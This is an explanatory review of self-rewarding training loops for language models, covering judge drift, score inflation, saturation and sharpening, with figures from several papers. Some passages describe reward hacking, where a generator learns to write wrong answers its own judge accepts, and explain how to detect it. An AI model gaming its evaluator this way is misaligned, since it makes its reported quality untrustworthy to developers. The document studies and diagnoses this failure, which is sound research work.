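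It is unclear how much of the rise in win rate came from better answers, because GPT-4 was the judge and language model judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed. In a blind test, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 requests, and the later models beat the baseline by wider margins than the earlier ones. This is evidence that quality improved, though longer answers can also sway people, and 50 requests is a small sample.

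Accuracy fell on questions with answer keys. From M1 to M3, it dropped by 2.6 points on GSM8K and from 35.48% to 31.86% on the trivia questions of Natural Questions. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, while the score for writing, humanities and similar subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They also note that the seed requests contained little reasoning, so the experiment was not a fair test of whether self-judging can teach mathematics.

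The evidence that the judge improves itself is in the third column of the table, and it is weaker than it looks. The 541 test answers make roughly 500 pairs, so the last gain of 1.3 points is about seven more correctly ordered pairs. The human grading examples had raised agreement by 13.6 points before the loop began, while both rounds of self-training together added 3.0. Another measure on the same test set relates more directly to how the loop picks winners. When M3 gave an answer a perfect 5, human raters had ranked that answer first only 43.2% of the time, compared with the 35% expected from picking at random among an average of 2.85 answers per request.

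The test answers stayed the same throughout, so nobody measured whether M3 could tell a good 2,500-character answer from a padded one. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary because they ran the loop in a single setting. They also leave open whether reward hacking can occur in the loop.

### Training the judge as well

The self-rewarding loop's preference pairs contain answers but no gradings, so the judge can improve only as a side effect of training the model to write better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, added a third role to train the judge directly. The researchers expected that a judge that didn't improve would lead to early saturation or, worse, reward hacking.

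In its new role as meta-judge, the model reads an answer and two gradings of it, then decides which grading is more accurate. DPO trains the model on these pairs of preferred and rejected gradings, along with the usual pairs of answers. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that already followed instructions, and fine-tuned it on the same human grading examples as Yuan and colleagues. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 requests and graded every answer eleven times.

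For each request, the software picked the answer whose eleven scores varied most, to train the judge where it was least certain. The meta-judge then compared every pair of gradings of that answer in both orders, for up to 110 comparisons per request.

To turn these readings into a ranking, the researchers used Elo scores, which come from chess. Each grading m has a score ε_m, and the chance that it beats grading n is

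$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n}}$$

The software uses the Bradley–Terry model again, this time to score gradings. It finds the scores that best fit the recorded wins, and the gradings with the highest and lowest scores become the preference pair. The software also weights each win to correct for the order in which the meta-judge read the two gradings. If the meta-judge chose the first grading in 80% of all its comparisons, a win by the first grading would count 0.2 and a win by the second 0.8. The meta-judge also favored long gradings, so the researchers dropped pairs whose preferred grading was longer than about 1,000 characters.

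### Keeping answers from growing

The judge favours long answers too, and choosing the highest-scoring answer each round makes them longer and longer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters this with a rule that treats close scores as equal and then decides by length. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets how close is close enough. The preferred answer is the shortest one whose score is at least

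$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for that request. The rejected answer is the longest one in a band of the same width at the bottom.

The carpet answers scored 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 2.00. At ρ = 0.4, the cut-off is 3.40, so three answers qualify and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer, even if it scored 3.67. The answer that scored 2.00 is alone in the bottom band, so it becomes the rejected one. At ρ = 0, the rule picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores, as before.

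The rule worked, but the researchers had to adjust it by hand between rounds. In the first round they set ρ to 0 and removed pairs whose preferred answer was longer than 2,500 characters. They raised ρ to 0.32 for the second and third rounds and to 0.4 for the fourth. Answers in the fourth round averaged 2,212 characters with ρ = 0 and 2,003 with ρ = 0.4, which is close to the average of 1,943 before the loop began. The researchers could correct the judge's bias this way because they had noticed it in advance and could measure it by counting characters. A bias towards confident tone or familiar phrasing would be much harder to correct.

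The correction can also go too far. In the version without judge training, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 in the last round shortened answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters and lowered the plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.11% to 31.95%. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for differences in length, rose slightly, from 34.68% to 35.83%. Which rate better reflects true quality depends on how much of the extra length was useful to the reader.

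### Better answers without better judging

The researchers ran the loop with and without judge training, using length control in both cases. They also measured how often each judge agreed with human rankings of Open Assistant answers, counting ties as half. The win rates in this table are length-controlled.

| | Win rate, answers only | Win rate, judge also trained | Human agreement, answers only | Human agreement, judge also trained |
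|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% with judge training and to 35.5% without it. The method as a whole clearly helped, but judge training's contribution is less clear. The two versions were 0.6 points apart after three rounds, and nearly all of the final difference appeared in the fourth, after the researchers had stopped training the judge. The versions also used different values of ρ and stopped training at different points. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, with error margins of about two points each.

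The right half of the table shows agreement with human rankings. In the version that trained only on answers, agreement fell by almost two points while the win rate rose by ten. Yuan and colleagues had reported that judging improves along with generation, but that effect did not appear in this experiment, which used nearly the same recipe on a smaller and newer model. Training the model's judging directly didn't produce a lasting improvement either. Agreement peaked at 66.64% after the second round and ended at 62.96%, slightly below its starting point. The test set had only 190 requests, so changes of a few points could be noise, but neither column has an upward trend.

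The researchers attribute the decline to the judge training on the model's own answers but being tested on other people's. They ran a second test on answers written by the original Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 as the reference instead of human raters. Each judge ranked seven answers per request, and GPT-4 compared the top one with the bottom one. Agreement rose over the four rounds, to 64.50% with judge training and 64.44% without it. By GPT-4's standards, then, both judges got better at ranking this kind of answer, and the one trained to judge only on human grading examples caught up with the other. On 170 pairs that weren't selected for extreme scores, the final figures were 57.44% and 52.97% respectively, where chance would give 50%.

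The generator improved even though these judges were weak. Picking the best and worst of seven answers helps, since large differences are easier to see than small ones. A bigger judge isn't always better. When the researchers replaced the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, the win rate fell to 24.63% after the first round. They suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the drop.

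### Score inflation

Training the judge had the side effect of making the meta-judge favor higher scores, which shows how a self-judging model can drift. The meta-judge chose the more generous of two gradings 63.04% of the time at first and 97.68% of the time after one round of training. By then, its choice depended almost entirely on which score was higher, so it gave hardly any information about which grading was more accurate.

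DPO then trained the judge towards the meta-judge's choices. On answers from the original Llama 3 model, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. The generator hadn't changed, so the rise came from the judge. Choosing the answers with the most varied scores probably made this worse, because generous and strict gradings of those answers differ most.

The meta-judge became more generous because it shares its weights with the other two roles. All the preference pairs contained either answers or gradings, so none trained it directly. Its position bias grew in the same way. When two gradings gave the same score, it chose the one it read first 47.79% of the time before the change and 87.75% afterwards. Reading each pair in both orders limits the effect of position bias, since a meta-judge that always picks the first grading gives each side one win. The procedure had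 no such remedy for generosity, which favors the same grading in either order and so pushes the judge in a consistent direction.

DPO uses only the order of the scores, so adding 0.6 to every one would leave all preference pairs unchanged. But the scale ends at 5, and as scores crowd towards the top, the gaps between good and very good answers shrink until random variation in the gradings can decide which answer wins. The judge partly offset this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points. The researchers still concluded that the inflation made the judge less able to tell answers apart. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and say that position bias limited further progress in the third.

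### Later attempts to teach judging

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers have since moved from prompting judges to fine-tuning and DPO, and more recently to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each output against a known result. This method suits judging when the better of two answers is already known, because a program can then check the verdict. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) trains a dedicated judge this way. The model identifies what the user wants, lists the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and gives its verdict at a fixed place in the text so that software can read it.

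A reward of this kind would have stopped the inflation in Meta-Rewarding, because it doesn't reward generous grading. But it needs pairs with trustworthy labels, which are the outside evidence that self-judging was meant to replace. The labels also go out of date as the generator changes, unless developers keep adding new ones.

Other designs try to work without labels. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) has a proposer that writes questions, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores both without an answer key. The judge's instructions guard against generous scoring by limiting answers with any factual, logical or calculation error to a score between 1 and 3, and giving correct answers with small omissions 4 to 7. A central part of the judge's training is a reward for writing output that the software can parse, which addresses the failure Yuan and colleagues saw when they left out the grading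 examples. But a wrong score in the right format earns the same reward as a correct one.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) uses one model both to write research reports and to select the criteria for grading them, with a separate reward for each role. The paper argues for sharing weights because writing and evaluating a report draw on the same abilities, such as understanding the question and handling evidence, so what the model learns as an evaluator should also improve its writing. Meta-Rewarding aimed for the same benefit and got some of it, but also showed that training one role can unintentionally change another.

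When there is no answer key, developers can also judge a critic by its effects. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a model to criticize a generator's answer so that the generator can revise it, and compares three rewards for this critic. The first rates the criticism alone on six qualities, including whether it is specific and faithful. The second depends only on the revised answer, and is 1 if that answer is better, 0.5 if it is equal and 0 if it is worse. The third covers the criticism and the revision together, based on whether the criticism found a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

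Criticism that merely sounds good is less likely to earn the second reward, because the answer has to improve. Bad criticism can still earn it if the generator improved the answer for other reasons, which is presumably why the third reward connects the two. All three rewards rely on another AI judge to rate the criticism or the revision. That judge may be better placed than a meta-judge comparing two numbers, but its errors still affect the critic's training, as the meta-judge's did.

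### Whether strong generators are good judges

All the loops above used models that are weak by current standards, so the problem might disappear as models improve. Song and colleagues found some support for this in mathematics, where the relative gain from self-filtering grew with pretraining compute. The most direct recent evidence on tasks without answer keys is less encouraging.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is preferred by experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find attacks that existing security tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least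 two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

On these pairs, other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models, agreed 60% of the time, which is narrowly better than chance. The other 18 scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. It does show that a model can be very good at producing work without being as good at judging it.

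More reasoning consistently helped only one model, Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still did worse.

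Fable 5 may also be weak at comparing proposals written for the same question, which matters more for training loops because they always compare answers to the same request. Of the 92 pairs, 74 contain proposals written for different questions, and Fable 5 was right on 69% of these. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found that on such pairs, models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, however.

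The benchmark's human judgements are also uncertain. Before discussion, and with all levels of confidence included, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgements were counted, and rose again when a large difference in scores was also required. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The commenter doubted that either the researchers or the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This objection weakens the claim that the models have poor judgement in general, but it applies less to training loops, where a judge grading hundreds of thousands of answers also works quickly and usually without searching.

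A different test of research skill gave almost the opposite result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert on each problem. It needed less than half as much sequential computing time to reach the same score, although this estimate is rough, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. Choosing promising experiments surely requires judgement, but Opus 5.5 also saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it could drop ideas that turned out to be bad. The models in *TASTE* had to decide from the text of the proposals alone, as a self-judging model does when it grades its own essays or research plans.

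## Why gains shrink after a few rounds

The self-rewarding loops described so far were short. Yuan and colleagues made two updates with the model's own grades, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* covers four rounds. Longer loops usually reach saturation, the point at which more rounds no longer improve true quality. This can happen without reward hacking, because the judge's verdicts eventually stop separating good answers from bad ones.

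A simplified loop makes the mechanism visible. Suppose the judge never changes and accepts answer y with probability h(y), and each update makes the generator reproduce the accepted answers in exactly the proportions in which they passed. One round then multiplies each answer's probability by h(y), so after r rounds

$$p_r(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,h(y)^r$$

Suppose a model gives three common answers to a prompt. The correct one makes up 40% of its output, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. A wrong answer with an obvious slip also makes up 40%, and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. The last 20% is a wrong answer that looks right, which the judge accepts 90% of the time. Over three rounds of training on the accepted answers, accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, 62% and 65%, and it cannot pass 67%. By the third round, the answer with the obvious slip is rare, and the judge accepts the other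 two at the same rate.

Real models do accept incompatible answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and later trained them on a different answer. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they accepted both the old and the new one as correct. The study used ordinary fine-tuning rather than a self-training loop. It also found that the gap between recognizing and producing a fact can close harmlessly. Models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually disappeared once they could do both.

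### Two or three useful rounds

Song and colleagues ran repeated self-training on Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In each round, the latest model solved GSM8K problems, wrote a short justification and a verdict on each answer, and trained on the answers it had accepted. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds at every size. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, this took four rounds. Larger models started with a larger relative gap but didn't get more useful rounds.

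For the 7B and 14B models, part of the first round's improvement came from better formatting. Song and colleagues found this by scoring the answers both strictly, accepting a final number only in the required format, and flexibly, accepting other formats too. The two scores differed before training but agreed after the first round. Because a model can only learn the format once, a developer who tracked only the strict score would overestimate both the first round's improvement and the drop in gains afterwards.

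A large first gain doesn't mean that more will follow. For the 7B model, ranking answers by the probability of the word "Correct" gave an initial gap of 7.2 points, compared with 4.1 for written verdicts, but the gap from the probability method almost disappeared after one round. Song and colleagues found that this method immediately pushes accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, which leaves the judge no mix of right and wrong answers to choose between, while written verdicts raise accuracy slightly on most questions.

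### Better first attempts, fewer solutions among many

Song and colleagues measured the variety of answers with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Over the rounds, the 7B model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Both can happen because accuracy rises on some questions and falls on others.

If the generator answers a question correctly with probability a, it solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the judge's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate on that question. Take an easy question, on which the judge accepts correct answers 1.5 times as often as wrong ones, and a hard one, on which it accepts wrong answers 1.5 times as often as correct ones. Three rounds have this effect:

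| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| One attempt, after | 77% | 1.5% | 39% |
| 64 attempts, before | about 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 64 attempts, after | about 100% | 63% | 81% |

The average for one attempt rises because the easy question gains much more than the hard one can lose. With 64 attempts, the easy question was already certain to be solved, so only the loss on the hard one changes the average.

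Song and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the judge. When they filtered the 7B model's answers with the answer key, the model lost no variety, because no wrong answer could pass the filter and come to dominate its answers to a question. When they used the 72B model as the judge, the model lost variety again. A stronger judge still accepts some wrong answers, and the generator converges on them.

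The loss also makes it harder to fix a self-training loop in later rounds. With eight answers per prompt, the generator in the example produces at least one correct answer to the hard question 34% of the time before training and 12% after, so even a perfect judge introduced then would usually have no correct answer to choose.

### When preferred and rejected answers converge

Answers can also become too similar in quality to form useful preference pairs. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four self-rewarding rounds on Llama-3.1-8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score both answers in each pair. Preferred and rejected answers both improved, but the rejected ones improved more, so the difference between their scores shrank by a factor of nine.

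Their explanation for why this matters starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, the quantity that tells the software how to change the model's weights. For one pair it is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

where r̂ is β times the log of ρ(y_w)/ρ(y_l), the same quantity as in the loss. The bracket is the change that makes the preferred answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. For two nearly identical answers, these almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket can be no larger than a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, and they conclude that training collapses as the answers converge.

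The bound holds for near-copies, but two answers can be equally good and still quite different. The bracket then stays large, and the model takes a full step in a direction that the judge picked almost at random. In their experiment, the ordinary loop's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round, by 9.8 points over the first two and 4.0 over the last two, so the loop slowed down but did not collapse. Vanishing updates and random labels could both have caused the slowdown.

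The proposed remedy draws the preferred and rejected answers in each pair from different generations of the model. In each round, the current model and the original fine-tuned model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. Bad answers from the original model therefore remain available after the current model has stopped writing them. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the preferred answer, it becomes the new preferred answer. The method then discards the future model and trains the current one on the improved pairs.

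Because each round trains a model twice, Wang and colleagues compared two of these rounds with four ordinary ones. They also tested the old rejected answers without the future model. The table gives the best round of each version on Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Ordinary loop | Old rejected answers only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds run | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 19.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
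| The same, length-controlled | 19.9% | 25.7% | 27.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4% | 13.4% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers. They mainly delayed saturation, since the win rate rose by 8.1 and 7.5 points in the second and third rounds but by only 1.9 in the fourth. The benefit also varied between models. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 18.1% to 35.9%, but Llama-3.1-70B's rose by less than a point.

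All these win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments. On GSM8K, which has an answer key, the 8B model scored 53.0% before the loop, 55.0% after the ordinary version and 56.3% after the full method. Some of the larger gain on open-ended requests quite possibly reflects style. Old and new answers differ in both style and quality, and a model trained to avoid the old ones learns both differences.

### Discounting pairs when successive models disagree

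If the judge can barely tell two answers apart, a developer can also keep the pair but trust its label less. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much to trust the judge by checking whether the model and its previous version rank the answers the same way. When two answers are similar in quality, small changes in the model's weights can reverse their order, so disagreement suggests that the label is mostly noise.

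They worked with Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which grade poorly when prompted. The judge's score for an answer is therefore the reward implied by DPO, which measures how much more likely the current model makes that answer than the original model did. The generator writes five answers to each prompt, and the current and previous models both rank them. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs that both models order the same way minus the share they order differently. From it the software computes C = (τ + 1)/2, which is simply the share of pairs on which they agree, and averages C over all prompts. It then trains on every preference pair in both directions:

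$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models agree on eight of them, C is 0.8 and the first step of the update is 60% as strong as usual. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the model separates the two answers in a pair further, but this loss is lowest when σ equals C, so the update stops there. Averaging C over prompts is a weakness because it weakens the update equally for clear and doubtful pairs from the same round.

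The researchers measured average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys, covering science questions, social situations and school mathematics:

| | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.24% | 49.35% |
| Two rounds of plain self-rewarding | 80.71% | 40.08% |
| Two rounds with a hand-picked constant C | 81.29% | 49.95% |
| Two rounds of CREAM | 83.37% | 50.51% |
| Two rounds with an external reward model and labels | 82.12% | 59.35% |

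Plain self-rewarding barely improved Llama-3 and made Llama-2 much worse. CREAM and the constant both prevented that decline, but neither improved on the starting model by much more than a point, while the external judge added ten points. Low agreement between successive models can be a sign that a label is unreliable, but it can't provide the correct label.

Successive Llama-3 models in the plain loop agreed on only 39% and then 46% of pairs. After the first round, they picked the same best and worst of five answers for just 3% of prompts, below the 5% expected from random choice. With CREAM, agreement on pairs was 73% and then 92%. Some of this increase is automatic, because weaker updates leave the model more like its predecessor. Successive models can also agree on the wrong order, and CREAM's accuracy at ranking answers never rose above about 70%.

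### A capability threshold and harder puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-judging with training on ground-truth labels. They used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. Puzzles with more islanders are harder. The models, from Google's Gemma 3 family, trained on puzzles with two or three islanders and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. Each model wrote eight answers per puzzle and judged each answer sixteen times. The software kept only answers with a clear enough majority of verdicts and paired them for DPO.

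The smallest model, with 1B parameters, rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and three of the four majority thresholds made it worse. The 4B model rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in one round. On a test set of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the 1B judge accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.02. The 4B judge accepted 26 and 21, a discrimination of 0.10, which is also low but was evidently enough for the model to improve.

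Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30% accuracy on these puzzles before self-judging helps, but the evidence for that figure comes from few models. Qwen2.5-7B started at 17% and gained two points from self-judging, compared with thirteen from training on labels. Qi and colleagues also cite other work in which models as small as 1.5 billion parameters improved themselves.

Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%. The third round raised accuracy with only one of the four thresholds and lowered it with the other three, and the gain was smaller than the variation between test runs. On puzzles with six to eight people, the model improved from 10.3% to 20.3% in two rounds and then stopped improving. When Qi and colleagues used ground-truth labels in the second round instead, the model solved 30.2% of these puzzles and 53.2% overall.

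The second round of training gained much less than the first, even though the judge's discrimination on the 100 test answers had risen from 0.10 to 0.44 after one round. One possible reason is that the test pooled answers to different puzzles. A judge can do well on such a test by accepting answers to easy puzzles and rejecting answers to hard ones, but that does not help it form preference pairs.

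The generator had not run out of correct answers either. Its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Song and colleagues saw a decline instead, but the nearly flat rate here still means that the loop made existing solutions more frequent and added hardly any new ones.

The 12B model did much better when the judge wrote criticism and the generator revised its answer. One round of training on failed attempts paired with their corrections raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for one round with labels. Revision can produce answers that the generator would rarely write on the first attempt, which gives the loop more to select from. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 12 correct ones, and for the 1B model the two numbers were nearly equal. On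 general mathematics problems, where Qi and colleagues used the simpler method without revision, the 4B model gained only one to three points on most benchmarks.

### A curve for the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this kind of slowdown with two equations. Let U_s be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects by judging them. Lower values count as better. The solver-verifier gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the model assumes that both quantities improve in proportion to how far G is above a final level G_∞:

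$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha k\,(G-G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta k\,(G-G_\infty)$$

The generator improves faster than the selected answers do (α is larger than β), so it catches up and the gap decays exponentially. The generator's total improvement is

$$U_{s,0} - U_{s,\infty} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,\big(G_0 - G_\infty\big)$$

If the selected answers don't improve, the generator gains the amount by which the gap closes. If they improve half as fast as the generator, the generator gains twice that amount. The generator can therefore improve more in total if the judge starts out better or keeps improving.

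On an exponential curve, each round's gain is a constant fraction of the previous round's. The 4B model gained 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points on the logic puzzles, so each gain after the first was roughly 0.3 times the one before. If that ratio held, all later rounds together would add less than half a point. But many curves would fit three numbers, and these numbers measure accuracy, not uncertainty.

The main problem with the mathematical model is how it measures uncertainty. Sun and colleagues compute uncertainty from the probability that a language model gives its own answers, so the measure improves whenever the language model becomes more confident, even in a wrong answer. The equations also assume that judging never gets worse, so they can't describe harmful judge drift. They describe the observed curves but aren't derived from how training works.

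Sun and colleagues predict that a limited amount of outside judging helps about equally whenever developers use it, and their own experiments are consistent with this. The logic puzzle results fit the prediction less well. The 4B model reached 53.3% when self-judging on small puzzles was followed by labels on medium-sized ones, but at most 48.0% when the labels came first. The labelled puzzles were harder in the better run, which may explain some of the difference.

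### Saturation and reward hacking in the curves

When a loop saturates, the judge's average score and true quality level off together. If the generator is exploiting the judge, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Suppose 60% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it accepts 66% overall. At saturation, these rates stay the same. If the generator instead learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the overall acceptance rate rises to 86% with no change in accuracy. The share of accepted answers that are correct drops from 82% to 63%, which a developer can detect by checking a small random sample of accepted answers against an answer key or with human raters.

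The score curve alone can be misleading. A rising score can come from a more generous judge, as it did in Meta-Rewarding. Scoring the answers from every round with one frozen judge removes that effect. A flat score doesn't prove saturation, because once a judge accepts nearly every answer, the score can barely rise even if hacking increases. Training on random labels can also lower quality, even when there is no particular weakness for the generator to exploit.

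Once both curves are flat, a single training round with ground-truth labels can help locate the bottleneck. If quality jumps, as it did on the logic puzzles, the generator was still producing better answers and the judge was failing to pick them out. If quality barely improves, pass@k with a large k shows whether correct answers have become too rare to select.

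## What a model learns when it rewards its own confidence

A self-training loop can also work without a judging prompt, by rewarding the generator for answers it was already likely to write. It either bases the reward on the probability the model gives each answer, or samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. These are the purest forms of self-judgement and the easiest to analyse mathematically, because the reward depends only on the generator's own probabilities.

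Unlike the prompted judges in the self-rewarding loops, a confidence reward can't give a low score to an answer the generator writes often, because it ranks answers exactly as the generator does. The weights it assigns to answers correlate with true quality on a prompt only if the likelier answers are also better.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of reward on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Two small Qwen3 models learned more when they were prompted to check their own answers than when they were rewarded for confidence. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the generator began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The benefit also depended on the prompt, since the 1.7B base model improved with only one of the two judging prompts tested. Countdown also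 favours self-checking, because checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this process sharpening, because training concentrates probability on the answers a model already scores highest. In the case they analyse most closely, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer. They accept that a model can't create new information this way, but sharpening can still help because a model's most likely answer is often hard to find.

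Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" 60% of the time and with "A" 40% of the time. After "The" it splits evenly between two continuations, and after "A" it always continues the same way. The most likely complete answer starts with "A" and has a probability of 40%, while the other two have 30% each. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with "The" and misses it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely answer if that answer's probability exceeds one half. Sharpening a model to that point means the search is done once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model.

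Whether a model's most probable answer is a good one depends on the model and the task. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where the most probable answer did no better than greedy decoding. A small model trained to compute the eigenvalues of matrices came within 1% of the true values on 20.2% of problems with greedy decoding. A search that kept 50 candidates found a correct answer on 60.4% of problems, but the most probable candidate was correct on only 19.2%.

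### Two prompts over three rounds

With log-probability as the reward, the KL-limited objective behind DPO has a simple exact solution. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(log π/β), so

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. For example, two prompts might each have three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The right answer starts at 0.40 on prompt A and at 0.35 on prompt B.

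| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, right answer | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Prompt B, right answer | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Prompt B, leading wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Average accuracy | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Average accuracy rises every round, even as the model becomes more likely to give a particular wrong answer to prompt B. The right answer to B also gains slightly at first, because both leading answers take probability from the third. The average can never exceed 0.50, the share of prompts whose most likely answer was right at the start. Always choosing the model's most likely answer would score 50% both before and after training.

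The result depends on the mix of prompts. If only 30% are like A and 70% are like B, average accuracy rises from 0.365 to 0.39 and 0.41, then falls to 0.40, 0.34 and eventually 0.30, even though the training rule stays the same throughout.

Updating the reward with the generator makes this happen faster. After three rounds, the original probabilities have been raised to the eighth power. With the original model's probabilities as a fixed reward, they would be raised only to the fourth power, but the eventual result would be the same.

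### A guarantee about confidence

Real training estimates each update from a limited number of answers, which introduces error. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this error in its analysis of the repeated loop. In round t, the current model π_t writes two answers to each of n prompts, and the reward for answer y to prompt x is log π_t(y | x). The update is a variant of DPO that also uses the size of the difference between the two rewards. It fits the next model so that the difference between the rewards implied by DPO matches this difference.

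Their main quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y_t* is the answer that model t considers likeliest. A confident model has a κ near 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand answers has a κ of 1,000. In the two-prompt example, κ falls from 2.5 to 1.37 over the three rounds.

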